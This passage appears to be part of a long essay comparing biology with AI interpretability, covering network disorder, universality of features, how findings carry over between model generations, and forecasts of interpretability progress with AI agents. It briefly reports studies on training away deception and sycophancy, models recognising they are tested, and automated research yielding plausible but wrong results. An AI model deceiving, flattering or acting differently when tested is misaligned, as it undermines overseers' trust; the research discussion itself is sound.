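A year later, two members of the team measured the difference. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) trained the skull networks further on only the region around the mouth. They taught each network to open the mouth in small steps and then close it, repeating this 30 times, and measured how much the rest of the skull had changed. The evolved network kept the face almost intact, while the trained networks gradually corrupted it, even though the researchers had searched for the settings that made them forget least.

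A simpler case explains why. Lehman and Stanley built a network by hand to compute |x|, which is x without its minus sign:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Later layers receive the sum, so a single weight there can change the slope on both sides at once. Training on positive numbers alone can then lower the slope to 0.25 and raise it back to 1, and the slope for negative numbers changes with it. In an ordinary trained network, many units affect both sides by different amounts, so each adjustment to the positive side disturbs the negative side, and returning the positive side to its original slope doesn't restore the negative side.

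Even the tidy networks needed suitable training targets. When the target slope jumped to 0.25, gradient descent partly broke the symmetry. When the researchers painted an X on one side of the skull, a change that doesn't fit its symmetry, the evolved network forgot badly too. Most of the other targets came from varying a weight in the evolved network, which gave it an advantage, so the researchers had an image-editing model draw some new ones. The evolved network still forgot less, although not every new target worked equally well.

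They also added spare units to the evolved networks, and forgetting got worse with each addition. Large language models have a lot of spare capacity, which is a reason to expect some disorder in them. But the experiment used tiny networks, and Stanley helped create Picbreeder, so it would be useful for other groups to repeat this work on networks from other sources.

### Training for order

If disorder comes from the way developers train networks, they may be able to reduce it. One approach is to limit the connections, as in OpenAI's weight-sparse language models, which have much smaller circuits than ordinary models but need far more computing power. Gao and colleagues checked that these circuits were necessary. When they removed only the few parts in a circuit, the model performed far worse on that circuit's task.

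Gao and colleagues have also tried to use sparse training to understand existing models. They train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two, so that a mixture of layers from both still works. Researchers could then study the sparse model as a readable stand-in for the original, but they would have to check that it reaches its answers in the same way.

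Another approach rewards regular activity directly. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, train a second network to compress the first network's activations into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. The first network is trained both to do its task and to keep its activations easy to reconstruct. The second network learns only from the activations it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it would adapt to the irregular ones, and training would push the first network less strongly to make them regular.

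With this method, gradient descent produced a butterfly network whose units followed the butterfly's shape much better than those of an ordinary trained copy. Sheppard and colleagues then tried the method on division in clock arithmetic with 97 numbers, a task closely related to the addition that Nanda and colleagues explained. The table gives the number of training steps the fastest version of the method typically took to reach grokking, the point at which the network could also answer new questions. Weight decay is a common penalty that keeps weights small.

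| Training | Ordinary | With the second network | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| With weight decay | 98,000 steps | 8,000 steps | 12 times |
| Without weight decay | 1,255,000 steps | 11,000 steps | 114 times |

Unlike the sparse models, these networks seemed to get better at their task by becoming more orderly. But the method isn't reliable yet. Two of the eight runs behind the 114-fold figure never learned to answer new questions within the limit, and another version failed in seven of eight runs. The second network also adds computation to each step. Nobody has tried the method on a large language model, and Sheppard and colleagues didn't test whether people could explain the more regular networks any faster.

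Sheppard and colleagues find mixed evidence about how orderly today's language models are. Researchers have found neat geometrical patterns in how models represent colours and days of the week. Yet GPT-5, released in 2025, did 18.3 per cent worse at following instructions after changes to the prompt that didn't affect its meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may represent well-covered topics in an orderly way and rarely mentioned ones in a jumble. This would be a problem for safety work, because models' behaviour would be hardest to explain in the rare situations that testers are most likely to miss.

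### Understanding the rule or the result

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording, Jonas's collaborator on the earlier microprocessor study, argued that researchers should look for order in how a network is trained rather than in the trained network. A programmer can write the code that trains a network to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines. The trained network has millions of weights, which store what it has learned about thousands of things, and there may be no short description of them. Lillicrap and Kording thought brains might be similar, with simple rules for development and learning that produce something nobody can summarise.

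*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues that a "learning mechanics", similar to the physics of motion and forces, is already emerging. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. They have also found simple laws that predict how performance improves as networks grow, and ways to transfer training settings from small models to large ones. They know the equations of training fully and can measure every quantity in them, which is rare in science, so the difficulty is complexity rather than hidden parts.

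But this theory would mostly describe averages and overall trends. Its proponents compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect the two to help each other. The history of biology suggests that a general theory won't explain particular mechanisms by itself. Darwin published his theory of natural selection in 1859, and population geneticists can now calculate how fast a useful mutation should spread, but none of this explained how the lac operon works or what the remaining 900 or so yeast genes do. A theory of training could still save time by predicting what kinds of circuit to look for, as early theories did for the retina.

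Explaining the trained network itself requires a stronger assumption, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The principle is that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise, meaning networks that do well on cases they haven't seen. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present this as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed without it.

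There is a reasonable argument that a network able to generalise should contain something to explain. A network can handle new cases only if it has picked up some regularity in the old ones. A regularity allows a shorter description, as an equation for a pendulum can replace a long table of its positions, and an explanation is also a kind of shorter description. The clock-arithmetic network fits this argument very well.

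However, the argument doesn't show that humans will be able to understand trained networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves note that a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. They also accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb. Moreover, a short description of what a network does may be wrong about how it does it. The two skull networks draw the same picture, but only the evolved one uses a compact method. The trained one never had to generalise, so it isn't a counterexample to the conjecture, but a language model could generalise well on most topics and still be a patchwork in places.

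### How to find out which is harder to explain

None of these experiments measures whether a trained network is harder to explain than an organism. Circuit size and forgetting are useful measures of disorder, but Thompson's circuit was small and still baffling, and a large circuit can be simple if it repeats a single motif. A better experiment would be to give people equal access to an evolved system and a trained one that do the same job, and time how long they take to predict the effects of new interventions.

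Researchers could start by giving each network in the Picbreeder pairs to people who don't know where it came from. After experimenting with the network for a fixed time, these people would predict how changing a weight they haven't tried will alter the picture. Their accuracy would replace the original study's judgement by eye. It would be just as important to include networks that evolved towards fixed targets without human selection, since natural selection didn't involve people choosing the tidy ones.

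The fruit fly offers a more realistic test. Lappalainen and colleagues' network uses the measured wiring of the fly's motion-vision system. Another team could train a network of the same size on the same task but let gradient descent set the wiring as well. If both networks took people about as long to explain, there would be no reason to expect trained wiring to be more opaque than the fly's. If the freely trained one took ten times as long, forecasts based on biology would have to allow for the difference, at least for circuits of this kind. The test would leave out growth, chemistry and everything else that makes a living fly hard to study, but it would separate how tangled the wiring is from how hard it is to access.

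## Whether findings carry over from one network to the next

Explaining a trained network is worth more if the explanation also applies to the next one. Biologists have long studied yeast, flies and mice partly to learn about people, and their findings often carry over. Interpretability researchers would benefit even more from such carryover, because AI companies replace their models so often.

### Why yeast can teach biologists about people

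Findings in biology carry over from one species to another because species are related. Yeast and humans inherited many of the same genes from a common ancestor that lived about a billion years ago. When a cell can't live without a gene, natural selection removes most of the changes that would stop the gene from working, so the gene keeps its function while much else changes. Biologists call this conservation. Yeast shares more than 2,000 genes with people, about 30 per cent of its genome, according to *Humanized yeast to model human biology, disease and evolution*. Both have RAS genes, which cause many human cancers when faulty. *From beer to breadboards* describes a 1985 experiment in which yeast without its RAS genes couldn't germinate, but could when researchers supplied a partly mammalian RAS gene.

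In 2015, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin tested on a large scale whether human genes could replace their yeast counterparts. They chose genes that yeast can't grow without and that have exactly one human counterpart. For each, they removed or switched off the yeast gene, added the human one and checked whether the yeast grew. It did in 176 of 414 cases, or 43 per cent. Adding earlier published results brought the total to 200 of 424, or 47 per cent.

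The similarity between the human and yeast versions of a gene was a poor predictor of whether a swap would work, except when they were very alike or very different. The process the gene belonged to mattered more. Human genes could replace 17 of 19 genes that yeast uses to make sterols, which are fatty molecules in cell membranes. But they couldn't replace any of the 13 genes tested from three groups of proteins, two of which help start the copying of DNA.

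The 47 per cent is probably higher than the share of all human genes that would work in yeast, because the researchers picked essential genes with a clear counterpart. But the test was also strict, because a human protein had to fit together with yeast proteins. One human protein failed to fit into the yeast proteasome, a machine that breaks down unwanted proteins, until the researchers changed one of its amino acids. Biologists can learn a lot about a human protein from its yeast counterpart even if the two aren't interchangeable.

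Complicated parts tend to carry over less well than simple ones. *The vertebrate retina* (Baden, 2024) describes this pattern in the eye, where light-sensitive cells are so well conserved that the red-detecting cones of lampreys, which are jawless fish, clearly correspond to ours. The types of ganglion cell, which carry more specific information, are harder to match across distant species. Even mice and rabbits wire their starburst cells differently. If the same is true of neural networks, findings about edges and grammar will carry over more easily than findings about goals, which matter more for safety.

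### One rhythm from many different circuits

Circuits can also produce the same behavior in different ways. A small circuit in the lobster's stomach produces a steady rhythm in which three groups of neurons fire in turn. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a computer model of it with three neurons and seven connections. They tried five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each connection, from zero to very strong. The possible combinations gave 5<sup>6</sup> × 6<sup>4</sup> = 20,250,000 different circuits.

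They then compared each circuit with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 measurements such as how long each burst of firing lasted. In 452,516 of the circuits, or 2.2 per cent, all 15 were in the normal range. These circuits included every combination of model neurons, and the strengths of six of the seven connections varied over the whole range tested. The seventh connection was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters. So researchers could infer something about a circuit from its rhythm, but not very much.

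Simulations show only that very different circuits could produce the rhythm, and real lobsters may vary much less. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned the conclusion in *Models wagging the dog*, using their own experiments and models. But the possibility means a biologist who has explained one circuit can't assume the explanation holds for another with the same rhythm. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out that disturbing the circuits can reveal hidden differences. For example, injecting current into a neuron may shift the timing of the rhythm by an amount that depends on how strongly the neurons are connected. Interpretability researchers can likewise ablate the same part in two models that give the same answers and check whether the answers still agree.

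### Likeness without a common ancestor

Two networks that start from different random weights have no common ancestor, so anything they share must come from similar training data, designs and training methods. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* compares this with convergent evolution, in which species evolve the same trait independently, as bats and dolphins did with echolocation. Researchers call the equivalent in neural networks "universality".

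The note cautions that the famous cases of convergent evolution involve abilities, and it isn't surprising that two networks trained for the same task both learn to do it. Sharing an internal feature is more like two species independently coming to use the same chemical, and sharing a circuit is more like the same mutation happening separately in two species. On this comparison, shared abilities should be common, shared features less so, and shared circuits rarest.

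Some networks do share descent. Companies often make several products from one base model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further for a particular purpose. Anyone can do the same with a model whose weights are public. A fine-tuned model starts with all of its parent's weights, so findings about the parent have a good chance of being true of the fine-tuned model too. This doesn't help when a company trains its next generation from scratch.

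### Shared features

The first hints of universality came from image networks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four networks with different designs, and some simple detectors also appeared in networks trained on pictures of places instead of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal. They also warned that two units can fire on many of the same images without detecting the same thing. For example, a fur detector and a dog-body detector would both fire on many pictures of dogs.

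Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, made a more systematic comparison of five GPT-2 models that had the same design and training data but started from different random weights. For each unit in one model, they found the unit in each other model whose activity correlated most closely with it over 100 million words and word fragments. They then subtracted the correlation they would expect between the unit and random mixtures of the other model's units. If the remainder averaged more than 0.5, they counted the unit as universal.

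In a medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of the 98,304 units (about 1.3 per cent) counted as universal, compared with about 4 per cent in the small version. The universal units usually had clear functions, such as responding to medical text or to a comma just before the current word. Gurnee and colleagues chose models that differed as little as possible, so we might expect even fewer matches between models from different companies.

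The percentage of units that match between two networks depends on an arbitrary threshold. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared small GPT-2 models in pairs and found that 5.7 per cent of units matched at a threshold of 0.5, 11.3 per cent at 0.4 and 2.4 per cent at 0.6. They also report that ablating the universal units changed a model's predictions substantially, while ablating all the others changed them very little. If so, a model hardly needs about 94 per cent of these units, which is surprising enough that other groups should check it.

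Counting matching units could miss many shared features. Suppose one network has a separate unit for each feature, and another spreads each of the same features evenly over n units. A feature's unit in the first network will then have a correlation of at most about 1/√n with any unit in the second. With 100 units that is 0.1, too low to count as a match, even though both networks have the feature. Nandan and colleagues cite a study that compared sparse autoencoder features rather than single units and found significant similarity between language models. But if Cammarata is right that nearly every unit has one main job, spreading explains few of the missing matches, and the low match rates suggest that separately trained networks divide up the work differently.

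### Shared geometry

Two networks might also organise their representations in similar ways overall, even if no single unit matches. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as models become more capable, they converge on the same statistical model of reality, whether they learn from images or text. The name refers to Plato's idea of a true reality behind what we perceive. They suggest three causes: fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger models are better at finding the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

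Huh and colleagues compared how vision models represent 1,024 Wikipedia images with how language models represent their captions. For each image, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model and counted how many of the ten matched. More capable language models agreed more with vision models, but the share that matched reached only 0.16, or between one and two in ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 shows strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement. They also accepted that some information exists in only one form, since it is hard to draw a picture that means "I believe in the freedom of speech".

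Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found support for the hypothesis in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They learned to translate one model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent pieces of text, into another's without any examples of the same text in both. The translations were close to the second model's own embeddings, which would be very hard to achieve if the two models arranged their texts in unrelated ways.

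In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) questioned how much the models really share, because larger models can look more alike by chance. Larger models have more layers, for instance, so a researcher who reports the best-matching pair of layers has more chances of a lucky match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and a similarity measure that compares all the distances between items fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are becoming more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

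Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubted even that vision and language models share neighbours. When they increased the number of images and captions from 1,024 to 15 million, the score for shared neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large collection, a vision model may match a car with others in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with others about the same make. They also found that the rise in agreement levels off for recent language models.

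Both criticisms may go too far. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the drop to 0.008 comes at least partly from a stricter test, because the ten nearest neighbours among 15 million items are much closer than the ten nearest among 1,024. They also show that Gröger and colleagues' correction can itself remove the trend. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, agreement on distances still rose with the size of the language model. They consider it an open question whether models converge overall.

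Interpretability researchers mostly want to transfer findings from one language model to another, which should be easier than matching text with images. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still agreed in the larger test. But shared geometry only shows that two models treat the same things as similar. The models could still compute those similarities in different ways, much as Prinz and colleagues' circuits produced similar activity from different parameters.

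### Shared circuits

A few components seem to recur across language models. Gurnee and colleagues mention induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. If "Mr Dursley" appeared earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mr". They also mention successor heads, which help a model produce "Tuesday" from "Monday". A researcher studying a new language model can reasonably look for both.

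The evidence from small networks is more mixed. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues studied networks trained on group operations, a family of mathematical problems that includes clock arithmetic. The networks consistently used the same general method, but their circuits varied from one training run to the next. For example, the clock-arithmetic network that Nanda and colleagues explained used five frequencies, and another run would probably settle on different ones. Someone who knew the general method would still avoid most of the work of explaining the new network, because finding its frequencies is easy. However, Gurnee and colleagues cite other studies in which networks learned entirely different algorithms for the same task.

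Researchers have also found that one language model can use the same components for several tasks. This reduces the work of explaining that model, since explaining one task partly explains others, but it doesn't show whether the next model will have the same components.

### How much knowledge can build up

The effect of all this on a forecast depends on u, the fraction of researchers' findings about one generation of models that still hold in the next. Suppose researchers add k new findings per generation. If they have S findings about the current models, they will have uS + k about the next ones. The total stops growing when the findings they lose equal the ones they add:

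(1 − u)S = k, so S = k/(1 − u)

The total levels off at 2k when u = 0.5 and at 10k when u = 0.9. If everything carries over (u = 1), it grows without limit.

| Generations studied | u = 0.5 | u = 0.9 | u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1k | 1k | 1k |
| 2 | 1.5k | 1.9k | 2k |
| 5 | 1.9k | 4.1k | 5k |
| 10 | 2.0k | 6.5k | 10k |
| Eventual limit | 2k | 10k | None |

Suppose a new generation of networks arrives every six months, and understanding a model well enough takes five times as many findings as researchers make in that time. If every finding carries over to the next generation, as nearly all do for biologists who keep studying the same species, researchers need two and a half years. If 90% carry over each time, they need three and a half. At 80% they get closer and closer to the number they need but never reach it, and at 50% they never get even halfway.

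Researchers also have to check which old findings still hold. If checking a finding takes a fraction c of the effort of discovering one, and they check everything, the limit falls to k/(1 − u + c). With u = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the limit is 5k instead of 10k. Easier ways of checking old findings could therefore be as valuable as a higher u.

The calculation assumes that k stays the same, but automated tools could raise k so much that u would hardly matter. Methods can also carry over when findings don't, as with the networks that learned group operations. But understanding larger models may take more findings, which would raise the target.

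None of the studies above measures u. Gurnee and colleagues compared models of the same generation. Nandan and colleagues found that over 80 per cent of universal units were still universal later in the same training run, but the later model was just the earlier one after more training.

Measuring u would be most useful for causal accounts, between one generation of a company's models and a successor trained from scratch. Researchers would list the accounts they had confirmed in the old model and write down what each one predicts about interventions in the new model, then carry out the interventions and count how many predictions came true. They should report separately on accounts of safety-relevant behaviour, such as how a model recognises that it is being tested, because common components like induction heads could raise the average even if none of the safety-relevant accounts survived.

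They would also need a long list of accounts. If 80 of 100 accounts survived, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points, so the eventual total could be from 3.6k to 8.3k. With 1,000 accounts, the range would narrow to between 4.4k and 5.7k.

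## Converting years of biology into years of interpretability

Biologists have solved some problems within a year of getting a parts list and have spent decades on others. The table compares the main cases. Where researchers began with a parts list, the count of years starts when they got it, because interpretability researchers also begin with one. Otherwise, the count starts when work on the problem began.

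| Case | Work began | Parts list | Causal account | Predictive model | Years | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm's touch reflex | 1970s | 1986 | 1980s | – | About 0 | – |
| Signals between the worm's head neurons | 1970s | 1986 | – | 2024 | 38 | – |
| Fly's feeding response to sugar | 2010s | 2024 | – | 2024 | Under 1 | 127 institutions (map) |
| All baker's yeast genes | By 1992 | 1996 | Incomplete | – | 30 so far | Over 6,000 in 2007 |
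| Whole cell of *M. genitalium* | 1995 | 1995 | Incomplete | 2012 | 17 | – |
| Direction of motion in the retina | 1963 | Incomplete | 1965 (procedure), 2011 (wiring) | 2016 (in part) | 2 or 48 | – |
| Genetic code | 1953 | – | 1966 | 1966 | 13 | About 20 in one laboratory |
| Lac operon | 1941 | 1997 | 1961 | – | 20 | – |
| Network that learned clock arithmetic | 2022 | At the start | 2022 | At the start | Under 1 | 5 |

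Headcounts are rare and these measure different things, so the dates are more useful. Biologists answered most of the narrow questions in 20 years or less, but after 30 years they still haven't explained every yeast gene. A forecast of how long it will take to learn how a model adds two numbers should therefore start from a much shorter time than a forecast for learning everything a model might do. The choice of question can change the forecast by decades, even before adjusting for the speed of computers.

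### Nine thousand experiments in 90 seconds

Randi and colleagues could fit about 9,000 stimulations into their worm experiment. At one every 30 seconds, these would take 75 hours. If a researcher can run 100 interventions a second on a neural network, the same number would take 90 seconds, which is 3,000 times faster.

The true gap is larger. The team also had to grow the worms on a drug that switched on their light-sensitive proteins, mount each worm under the microscope, and identify its neurons by comparing their colour, position and size with an atlas. The worms' responses varied, so the team measured some pairs of neurons as many as 59 times. A neural network normally gives the same response to the same input, so a researcher could stimulate each of 188 units once, record all the others, and finish in two seconds. A reasonable round figure for the overall speed-up is 10,000 times.

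It doesn't follow that a problem that took biologists 50 years would take two days. Seventy-five hours is about two working weeks, and the worm project took far longer than that. Some of the work, such as designing the experiment and deciding what the results meant, would take just as long with a network. If a share f of the original time goes on work that becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by:

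speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much extra processors speed up a program. The table applies it to a problem that took 50 years.

| Share of the work that speeds up (f) | Years if that work is 100 times faster | Years if it is 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25.3 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 10.4 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

Increasing the speedup from 100 times to 10,000 times saves less than six months in every row, while raising f from 0.8 to 0.95 saves more than seven years. So the exact speed of experiments on networks hardly matters. Thomas Kwa of METR has applied similar reasoning to programming. A commenter on his post wrote that if people spend half their time on necessary work other than coding, even instant coding can only double their output.

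### How much of the delay was access

Nobody has measured f for any of these cases, but the dates allow rough estimates. Worm researchers waited 37 years after the map for recordings of how neurons influence one another, then built a good predictive model within about a year. If better access would have removed the whole wait, f is 37/38, or about 0.97.

In retina research, 57 years passed between Barlow and Levick's 1965 proposal and the 2022 measurements that supported the theory of slow and fast inputs. For the last eight of those years, a suitable sensor existed, but researchers were still looking for the right way to use it. If better access would have saved all but those eight years, f is 49/57, or 0.86.

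Working out the genetic code took 13 years. Faster experiments would have shortened the five years after the first codon was identified, and perhaps the two years Nirenberg spent setting up his cell extracts. They would not have helped the theorists of the 1950s, who had no experiment to speed up. Counting both periods, f is about 7/13, or 0.54.

Yeast gives the lowest figure. Genes first mentioned since 2000 reached ten articles' worth of research in about 14 years instead of 20. If modern instruments cut the time for some of this work to almost nothing, that work had taken 6 of the original 20 years, so f is 0.3.

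With these values, a 50-year problem would take a network researcher between about 18 months (the worm) and 35 years (yeast). Both ends are probably too extreme. The worm figure assumes that every year of waiting was due to a shortage of data, but biologists may also have lacked ideas without being able to tell. The microprocessor study suggests that this can happen, since complete data did not make up for unsuitable methods. The model that ended the worm researchers' wait also predicts responses without explaining what causes them. In yeast, modern instruments didn't remove the wait for new strains to grow, which network researchers don't have. Many yeast genes also took a long time because few people worked on them. The true f for networks is therefore probably higher than 0.3.

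The formula also assumes that the rest of the work takes as long as ever, which is too pessimistic in one respect. Researchers get good ideas partly by discarding bad ones, which they can do much sooner if each test takes a minute. Retina researchers needed years to discover that their results depended on the size and flicker of the light, whereas someone studying a network could try hundreds of patterns in an afternoon. But fast experiments also produce many results that somebody has to interpret. A trained person needs one or two hours to read each of Anthropic's attribution graphs, however quickly a computer draws it.

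### How many people are working on it

Converting calendar years also requires knowing roughly how many people were working in each field. Reliable headcounts for interpretability are hard to find. If 100,000 people were working on making AI more capable in early 2025, the guess of 0.1 per cent in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* would mean about 100 were working on interpretability.

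Even by a generous estimate, interpretability has far fewer people than yeast research, which had more than 6,000 in 2007. A thousand interpretability researchers would need six years to do as much work as yeast researchers did in one, and 100 would need 60. This supports the optimists, because little work has gone into interpretability so far and much more could.

But a large field can still neglect many of its questions, as yeast researchers have, and choosing a good question can matter more than the size of the field. About 20 people in Nirenberg's laboratory worked on the genetic code between 1961 and 1966, which adds up to at most about 100 person-years. Even with other groups' work, the total was tiny compared with a single year of yeast research.

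### From a fraction to a date

Yudkowsky and Soares's guess that interpretability is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to dealing with AI's biggest problems sounds like a forecast of centuries. Whether it is one depends on how fast the effort grows. Suppose that progress is proportional to all the effort so far, and that this total doubles every year. The field then needs as many years as it takes to double 1 until it reaches 50 or 5,000:

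log<sub>2</sub> 50 = 5.6 years

log<sub>2</sub> 5,000 = 12.3 years

Counting from 2025, that means between about 2031 and 2037. Amodei, who is far more optimistic, expected a reliable "MRI for AI" between 2030 and 2035. The two forecasts have different goals, but their similar dates suggest that the sides disagree less about timing than about whether the effort will grow and whether growth will help. If the effort grows more slowly, the dates will be much later.

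| Yearly growth in total effort so far | Years from 1/50 | Years from 1/5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 6 | 12 |
| 50 per cent | 10 | 21 |
| 30 per cent | 15 | 32 |
| 10 per cent | 41 | 89 |
| Effort per year stops growing | 98 | About 10,000 |

The last row assumes that the total doubled in the latest year, so that year's work equals half of everything done so far. At that rate, the rest would take 98 years if 49 times as much work remains, or about 10,000 years if 4,999 times as much remains.

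Human researchers could sustain the doubling for only part of this range. With a 50-fold increase, the interpretability workforce would grow from 0.1 per cent to 5 per cent of the size of the 2025 workforce that makes AI more capable. That is ambitious but possible. A 5,000-fold increase would require five times that entire 2025 workforce. The field would need a great deal of work from AI to reach the goal from 1/5,000 in 12 years.

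The other assumption is that progress is proportional to effort. In the biological cases, progress was sometimes faster than this and sometimes slower. Progress on yeast genes, for example, almost stopped while the field was still large. If progress in interpretability grew only as the square root of effort, it would need 50<sup>2</sup> = 2,500 times as much effort instead of 50 times, and the estimate of 6 to 12 years would become 11 to 25 years. It would take even longer if some findings didn't carry over to the next generation of models.

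By contrast, biologists had deciphered none of the genetic code's 64 codons by the end of 1960, after seven years of work, but they finished six years later. A projection based on the number of codons solved by 1960 would have implied that they would never succeed. A general method for reading networks could similarly make the current fraction irrelevant, whether it is 1/50 or 1/5,000. Yudkowsky and Soares did not calculate that range, either, so the dates derived from it illustrate how much growth matters and are not forecasts.

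### Research by AI agents

AI agents can already do some safety research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that outperformed people on one well-specified problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They wrote that alignment was held back because it had far more promising directions than people to pursue them.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this to ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. Five agents worked on each behaviour. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour, check its scores on several tests and try again, for up to 48 hours. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They proposed ideas for seven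 of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

The comparison favoured the agents. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well partly by luck. But running the AI cost only about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

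The agents trained the bad behaviour away without anyone having to understand the network, much as doctors used lithium without knowing how it works. Agents could use the same trial and error in interpretability wherever researchers can score an explanation automatically, for instance by asking agents to find circuits planted in a network. But Chen and colleagues found that when agents tried to improve their score on a single test, their methods didn't generalise. Agents that learned to find planted circuits might therefore do no better on an ordinary language model.

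If agents could interpret circuits as well as people do, they could do much of the work that remains once experiments are fast. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits. At two hours each, one million would take 2 million hours, or about 1,000 years for someone working full time. Paying people $150 an hour would cost $300 million, while running agents at $4 an hour would cost $8 million. Neither figure includes the computing power for the experiments. An AI company could afford the $8 million for every major release.

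### Judging what is worth doing

Explaining a network also takes judgement, and AI models seem to be worse at this. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for safety research. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs on which they had clear and confident preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another researcher. Most models did little better than guessing, including some of the best at other work.

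With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. That is a small sample, but research teams often have to choose between proposals that address the same question, as those 18 pairs did. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models had done little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Both might do better with more time. Even so, the results suggest that people will have to choose the questions for a while yet, and their judgement is part of the work that doesn't speed up.

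Misjudging finished research may be a bigger problem than misjudging proposals. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could fail even if the AI isn't sabotaging it. On tasks that are hard to check, the results might look convincing but contain errors that both people and AI miss, leading developers to wrongly believe that a model was safe. Interpretability is especially vulnerable to such errors, because several of its methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. If an agent wrote a million explanations and a tenth of them were wrong, researchers could become more confident without understanding the networks any better.

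Researchers can reduce this danger by requiring each explanation to predict the result of an intervention that the agent hasn't tried. A computer can check such predictions at almost no cost, an advantage over most other kinds of safety research. This test works less well for questions about a model's goals, where researchers may not know which intervention would distinguish a correct explanation from a wrong one.

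### Whether AI helps interpretability more than it helps the models

AI labour also speeds up the development of new models. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, but this figure is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Still, METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In that case, even the most optimistic of the forecasts above would be too slow.

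If AI speeds up interpretability research and model development equally, interpretability doesn't catch up. Suppose that without the speedup, understanding models well enough would take ten years and a new generation would arrive every six months. Developers would release 20 generations in that time, and they would still release 20 if both went faster by the same factor.

| Speed-up of interpretability | Speed-up of model development | Years needed | Generations released |
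|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 | 20 |
| 2 times | 2 times | 5 | 20 |
| 4 times | 2 times | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1.3 times | 2 times | 7.7 | 31 |

Interpretability could gain more from AI agents than model building could. So few people work on it that a modest number of agents would multiply its workforce, whereas the same number would barely add to the workforce that builds models. Agents can also run nearly all interpretability experiments in software, and many of those experiments need little computing power compared with training a new model.

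Companies can measure a model's abilities more easily than how well anyone understands it, and AI agents have so far done best where they have a score to improve. Model developers also have far more money to spend on agents than interpretability researchers do. Judging by results so far, AI is probably speeding up model development at least as much as the search for causal accounts of how models work, although it may help more with narrower interpretability tasks that a computer can check.

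Companies could change this by giving more of their agents and computing power to interpretability. Outsiders can't easily find out how much companies give it now. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion.
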